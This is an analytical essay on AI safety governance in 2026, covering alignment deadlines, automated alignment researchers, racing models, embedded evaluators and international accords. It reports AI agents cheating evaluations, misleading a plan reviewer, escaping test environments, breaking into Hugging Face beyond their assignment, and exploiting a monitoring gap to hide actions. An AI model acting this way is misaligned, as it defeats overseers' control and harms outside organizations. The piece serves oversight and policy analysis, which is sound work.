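| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Capability | OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Capability, with safety as one use | Not stated |

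The 2023 plan was for an automated *alignment* researcher. The system due in 2028 is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is probably true, but a company could meet the 2028 deadline with a system used only to make models more capable. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

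The intern is the only one of the four that anyone has declared finished. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had reported much the same definition in March, so OpenAI did not invent it for the announcement. But the company named no minimum success rate for meeting the goal, and "under human direction" is loose enough to cover frequent intervention. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

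Anthropic will have more trouble judging its interpretability goal, because nobody can tell whether a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how many a second team finds. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. Flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find. In September 2026, after investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits cover more than interpretability, but a method that reliably detected most problems ought to have helped.

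### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

The idea behind the superalignment plan outlasted the team, partly because people took it with them when they left. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a primary author of the weak-to-strong paper, later worked on automated alignment research at Anthropic, whose researchers have run several tests of the idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced safety failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

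A test the next month applied the 2023 plan to a problem the 2023 team had itself worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Two human researchers had spent a week on existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on, but it produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. Some of the copies also cheated. For example, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher.

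*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went on to cover ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they could not copy good behavior from a stronger model. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

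The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents passed the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

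On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers 20 percent. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the human figure averages six people's proposals, while Claude's averages the final results of several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts. Claude led the best human proposal by only 20 percent. The human researchers also never saw a score or got a second try. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

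They also tried something closer to the original plan, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet got the early version to 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimizing for that audit, so the released model may be better aligned in ways the audit misses.

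A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that later agents might. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

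The study's biggest caveat is the qualifier in the paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic's blog drops the qualifier and calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The 2023 team wanted an automated researcher for the opposite kind of problem, where people can't tell good work from bad. The study makes half of their plan look sound, since AI systems can clearly search for fixes faster and more cheaply than people once somebody has built a reliable test. It does little to show that the plan would work for problems without such a test.

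### Focus, or an easier problem

The case for deadlines is stronger in alignment than in most research, because the work has to be ready before the systems it is meant for. Amodei thought in 2025 that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he was right about that and about his "MRI" taking five to ten years, the MRI would come too late, and a company that never compared the two dates might not notice. A public date also gives outsiders grounds to complain if the company misses it. Fortune could report a broken promise in 2024 only because OpenAI's promise had included a number.

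In the goal-setting experiments, specific targets helped people who roughly knew how to do a task and could hurt those who didn't. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a team facing a deadline to do it can most easily succeed by working on a related problem where it can measure progress.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why automating alignment research could be dangerous even if the automated researchers have no wish to deceive anyone. A developer ultimately needs one overall judgment of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. No benchmark provides that judgment, so someone has to decide how much each experiment matters and how the experiments fit together, and people are bad at this. AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the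 mistakes that human reviewers don't catch.

The evidence can also mislead even when each study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a one in five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they all share a false assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5 percent. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

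Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a developer knowing it has failed to find a solution and wrongly believing it has found one. A deadline makes the first outcome more embarrassing, which pushes people toward the second. In July 2027 a company could announce that its agents had sharply reduced ten kinds of misbehavior, including on larger models and hidden tests, and every number might be correct even if alignment remained unsolved. Kennedy's engineers could not have met their deadline this way, because nobody would have mistaken a simulation, however good, for a moon landing.

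Deadlines work better for decisions than for discoveries. No company can promise to solve alignment by a certain month, but it can promise that a named group of outside researchers will publish by then whether they are convinced the problem is solved, and it can say in advance what it will stop doing if they aren't. In its footnote, OpenAI already left the verdict to the research community, but it didn't specify who would ask for that verdict or what would happen if the answer was no.

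## Whether rival labs and states meet the conditions for delegation

An army can safely let its officers decide how to carry out their orders only under certain conditions. Five of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command describe these conditions: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative, and acceptance of risk, which in practice means tolerating honest mistakes. Officers must also answer to someone for what they do. AI developers and governments may meet these conditions in some relationships and not in others. The staff of one company share an employer, and American companies share courts and a government, but the United States and China share none of these.

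### Competence

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their assignment and did it anyway, while others refused.

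Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

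OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, so they fixed the problems they could see and testing resumed within days. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

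Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that occurred during tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These counts are a poor way to rank companies, because the companies that search hardest will find the most incidents.

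Independent grades allow a better comparison. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's summer index, in which seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first and led in five of six areas, but the industry failed on existential safety. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reported the same week that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence for now, so it was unlikely to design an index favorable to companies trying to build it.

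iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports December results from Gray Swan, a safety startup that tests AI models. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task 0.8 percent of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read. OpenAI's first place calls for some caution because Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, though the startup says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. If the least careful developer can cause harm that affects everyone, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent matters more than the best score.

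### Trust and the racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry between teams building AI affects the care they take. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity, so when e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

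Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its care by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But it wins one time in n, and each of those wins is now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (n × e),

or at full care if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams or the enmity therefore halves the care they take, unless they were at full care to begin with.

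If each team knows only its own skill, c, it chooses s = c / (ne − e + 1). If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's care equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If it took any more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own care and overtaking. In both cases care again stops at 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
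| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has little room to be careful. In these examples ignorance is always safest, but once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can either add to the danger or reduce it. AI developers publish test results for their main models, so they are closest to the last column.

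The model assumes that there is one prize, that care always slows a team down, that only the winner's care matters, and that teams choose once and cannot make agreements. Later work has questioned these assumptions. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators can make safety profitable. The Anh Han and colleagues found in 2020 that teams that ignore safety tend to win short races, but that in some longer races, making everyone take precautions can leave society worse off. Katja Grace argued in 2022 that if a careless victory would probably destroy the winner too, rushing is a mistake rather than a rational gamble.

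Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether care slows AI labs down. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test of cheating, so care and speed don't always conflict. But OpenAI says its safety work after July came at significant cost and delayed its research.

American developers have at least talked about racing less. When Dario Amodei called in September for a slower pace, Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a product on 7 October, and Google announced one the next day. These launches are weak evidence about the pace of frontier training, but nobody has said how much slower the pace should be. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Center for AI Safety's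 *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

Trust can also break down inside a company. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who believe Balesni's version will be slower to report the kind of warning that OpenAI missed in May.

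### Shared understanding

OpenAI and Anthropic say that people could lose control of AI, but they emphasize different remedies. Anthropic's Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand disasters. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the two men compared AI safeguards to better roads and seat belt laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. After the July incident, OpenAI also accepted that it might have to pace its models' capabilities so that safeguards could keep up.

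The US government's view of AI risk is harder to determine. President Trump has called claims about AI risk a "hoax" and promised not to "stifle" the technology, yet his September accord with AI companies treats the risks as serious enough to need outside checks. His government's AI Action Plan presents losing the lead in AI as the main danger.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. A Chinese safety framework from 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, so China and the United States could share some understanding of that danger. But American officials fear that China will catch up, and Chinese officials fear that the United States will hold their country back. If American officials respond by restricting chip exports, they confirm the Chinese fear.

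### Disciplined initiative

For a developer, disciplined initiative would mean stopping profitable work when it threatens the larger purpose, without waiting for an order. OpenAI did this in August, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, and the public learned of these events on 23 October.

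The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By December Gray Swan was testing a successor. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These were real sacrifices, and nobody ordered them. But each company acted after its own models had misbehaved, paused for weeks rather than months, and decided for itself when to resume. None has yet had to remain paused while a rival pulled ahead. OpenAI's repairs are also hard to judge from outside. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions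 from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI now has clearer internal rules for stopping. When the monitoring system sends one of its most severe alerts, the people on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the default is to act, as it is in the Army's rule for doubtful cases.

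### Accountability and tolerance of error

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it tested increasingly powerful models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he wants the court to change the company's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The allegations are unproven, but the suit gives American developers someone to answer to besides themselves, while no court could hold the Chinese and American governments to account in the same way.

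California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The requirement covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in like July's may not count.

Holding people accountable can conflict with tolerating their mistakes. OpenAI's tests were meant to be like an army's training exercises, where mistakes do little harm, and the harm was fairly small even though it spread to another company. The agents obtained limited private data, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. If every admission leads to a lawsuit, companies will admit less. METR wrote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected some of its drafting and redaction choices,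 but not its conclusions. American aviation has a compromise in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

### Checking instead of trusting

Rivals that distrust each other can still make a deal if each can check that the other is complying. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying that a Russian missile violated its terms.

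The racing model gives a rough estimate of how much such checks could help. With two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of skill, each team chooses a care level of 0.5 and wins half the time, so its expected gain is 0.25. If both took full care (a level of 1), each could expect 0.50. A team that secretly cut its care to 0.82 would win about two races in three and could expect 0.54. Cheating would add only 0.04, so a modest penalty would remove the temptation if someone could detect the cut.

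Detecting it requires people inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review, begun in February 2026, in which METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators more access, similar to what employees have.

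Anthropic has gone further toward keeping this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, but Anthropic still chooses them.

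In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

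Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

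Even full access would achieve little if nobody had to act on the findings, a concern that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises about evaluations that carry little weight in development decisions. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic can publish a criticism but cannot stop a training run. Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill for access. METR took no payment for its investigation in July and August, but OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could redact anything that was not public.

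Rival states can verify even less about each other than rival labs can. Inspectors outside a missile plant could count what came through the gate, and inspectors might count AI chips in a data center, but they could not see from outside how carefully a lab conducted a training run. American companies already withhold information from evaluators they have invited, and a Chinese laboratory would have more reason to withhold it from American inspectors.

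The table summarizes how far each condition holds, although several entries could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Condition | Inside a lab | Between American labs | Between the US and China | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Partly | Very uneven | Hard to tell | Outside testing, which exists for many models |
| Trust | Strained at OpenAI | Little | Very little | Evaluators, on trial at two labs; no inspection between states |
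| Shared understanding | Mostly | Partly | Little | Narrow prohibitions, mostly still proposals |
| Disciplined initiative | Improving | Some, after incidents | No clear example | Stopping rules, which labs write for themselves |
| Accountability | Yes, to managers | Partly | None | Liability and reporting duties, both new |
| Tolerance of error | While errors stay small | While errors stay small | While errors stay small | None yet |

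Evaluators, regulators and courts cannot substitute for tolerance of error because they act after a mistake, which is too late if the mistake is an irreversible loss of control. Containment would be a substitute, since it would let developers make mistakes safely in testing, as armies do in training. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, under current systems, developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

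## Setting a shared AI intent without a commander

Rival AI developers and states have no equivalent of Grant, who could choose the wording of an order, settle disputes over its meaning, allocate troops and ask for the removal of generals who failed. Groups of equals have to find other ways to do these four things.

Choosing the words of the intent is the easiest of a commander's jobs to replace, since anyone can draft a sentence and rivals can sign it. Settling disputes over its meaning requires a body whose answer the parties will accept. Resources matter because a poorer country may share the purpose but be unable to afford to pursue it. Removing a failing agent is the hardest job to replace, because nobody can dismiss a state. Other states have to penalize failure or refusal instead.

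### Agreement without an author

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central has no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People can settle on one without anyone having the authority to impose it.

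Schelling used the idea to explain limits in war. Armies in the Second World War had poison gas but largely didn't use it on the battlefield. "No gas" was easy to agree on without talking, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is similarly simple, but an agreement to slow AI development is not, because it leaves open how much to slow down.

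Focal points help when everyone wants to make the same choice, but they do little to restrain someone who gains by breaking a rule that others keep. Even small conflicts of interest can make them fail. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich paid pairs of people for picking the same option. A prominent label worked well when both players earned the same amount, but coordination often failed when each player earned slightly more from matching on a different option. AI rivals have much larger conflicts of interest, because a freeze at today's level favors whoever is ahead.

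### Many centers and a penalty for staying out

The Swiss village of Törbel has shared its summer pastures for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half the money. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described Törbel in *Governing the Commons* (1990), along with other communities that managed a shared resource without putting the state or a private owner in charge. Where such arrangements lasted, users generally helped make the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and people had easy ways to settle disputes.

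Ostrom later recommended a polycentric approach to climate change, in which many overlapping and partly independent bodies make decisions. She thought cities, companies and states could start cutting emissions and build trust without waiting for a treaty. AI has the beginnings of such a system in California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act and the companies' own policies. But work on a dangerous model is easier to hide than cows on a shared pasture. It could also hurt everyone, including people whose own rules were good, while a careless herder damages only one pasture.

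Experimentalist governance, which the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor explain in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), adds a central forum with limited powers. Participants agree on a broad, provisional goal. Companies and local authorities try different ways of reaching it and report their results to peers, who ask why some did better than others. The participants then revise both the goal and the methods. Anyone who refuses to take part faces a "penalty default", an outcome bad enough to make participation look better.

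The penalty matters because companies usually know more than regulators about what is feasible. A company that would lose money under a new rule can claim that no alternative exists. But if it will lose its market unless somebody finds an alternative, it has a reason to look for one. Peer review can also show that the company's claim is false if a competitor has already succeeded.

### The Montreal Protocol

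Sabel and Victor's main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics factories. Its ultimate objective, stated in the preamble, is to eliminate emissions of substances that deplete ozone. The first controls fell well short of that, requiring industrialized countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it within about a decade. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

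The treaty made such revisions fairly easy. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds even countries that voted against it, without a new ratification. In practice, members have made these adjustments by consensus. Still, a country that objects knows the others could outvote it, a threat that the countries that blocked the final text in Antalya did not face.

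Separate committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, fire-fighting chemicals and other uses. Most members were engineers from companies that used the chemicals. The fire-fighting committee found that most halon escaped during tests, training and accidents, so users could cut emissions sharply before anyone had a substitute. Electronics companies had been cleaning circuit boards with a CFC partly because American military specifications called for it. They worked with the military to test other cleaners, and the military changed its specifications. By 1989 the experts thought users could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000, and governments adopted the full phase-out in 1990.

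**Essential uses.** After the phase-out, a government could ask for an exemption if it showed that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. It also had to show that no acceptable alternative was feasible and that recycled stocks could not meet the need. The experts reviewed each request, and the members decided on a quantity for a limited period. Asthma inhalers were the main case until manufacturers replaced their propellants. A looser test for the pesticide methyl bromide worked less well. In 2005, when industrialized countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its baseline, though these fell to almost nothing over the next decade.

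**Trade measures.** From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products that contained CFCs from them. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show they were following its rules.

Scott Barrett, whose experiments tested pledge and review, has argued that these measures changed the incentive to join. Suppose joining costs a country 3, and staying out costs it 10 times the members' share of world trade. If members have 20 percent of trade, staying out costs 2, so the country stays out. At 40 percent, staying out costs 4, so it joins, which raises the penalty for the next country. The tipping point is 30 percent. The drafters kept the treaty from starting below the tipping point by delaying its entry into force until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified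 it. South Korea, which exported many products containing CFCs, joined in 1992.

Rich members set up a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs, and it has since approved more than $4 billion. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, other members restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid it to close its factories, which it did by the end of 2000. The combination of pressure and money worked even though nobody could remove Russia's government.

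Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. A UN scientific assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In a NASA-led simulation in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This is a better estimate of what would have happened without the treaty than anyone has for the Paris Agreement, because ozone chemistry is easier to predict than government policy.

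The Protocol also had advantages that AI may lack. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating from another country by measuring the air, which they cannot do for a careless training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

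### Declarations, commitments and accords on AI

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories wanted AI to be safe and "human-centric", and each could decide what that required. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report reviews evidence on risks but does not rate governments' performance.

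At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders could check whether the frameworks had been published, and in March 2025 METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, including a draft from xAI. Samsung and Mistral were among the eight without one.

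The easiest part of the promise to check is whether a company has published a framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text gave nobody the power to settle the dispute, so it ended there. The text also gave nobody the power to judge whether Anthropic's later decision to drop its own pause commitment was consistent with what it had signed.

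The next summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. New Delhi's declaration of February 2026 had more than 80 endorsements, this time including the United States. It dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits, through voluntary programs, and required little of American developers.

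The UN took a more modest approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, with the dialogue scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military AI. Governments approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could help countries share a picture of the risks, as the ozone scientists did, but there is no schedule of controls for its reports to inform.

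Companies then began to propose their own purpose. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" that September. He proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation, and unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Coordination is harder because each company would need to know what pace the others had accepted. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

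Amodei and Altman returned to the subject on 30 November. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that leading Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national AI advisory committee, would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with a stake in the industry set its pace. He preferred something like civil aviation's system of safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan, who moderated the forum, agreed that AI had already begun to improve itself, so the experts and the American executives disagree less about the danger than about how to respond to it.

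The White House accord of 29 September includes more procedures for carrying it out than the earlier texts did, but each company chooses its own auditor and methods. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. A useful test will be whether two companies with the same fault get the same verdict.

| Effort | Who wrote the intent | Who interprets it | What is reviewed | After a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
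| Bletchley, 2023 | Governments, with Britain as host | Each signatory | Evidence on risks | Nothing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Britain and South Korea, with companies | Each company | Published frameworks, by outsiders | Criticism |
| Paris and New Delhi | Governments | Each signatory | Little | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue | General Assembly | No shared limit to interpret | Evidence on AI | Not applicable |
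| Amodei's essay | One chief executive | Each company that agrees | Some work at two companies | Criticism |
| White House accord | White House and six companies | Auditors and board committees | Each company's controls | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Each government | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have so far talked about AI as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed their first AI dialogue, held that September, under the two countries' trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the dialogue. Tying the dialogue to trade gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

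The two governments used different names for their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The different names are harmless as long as both sides mean all AI, but they would matter if one side later argued that an incident with an ordinary chatbot did not count.

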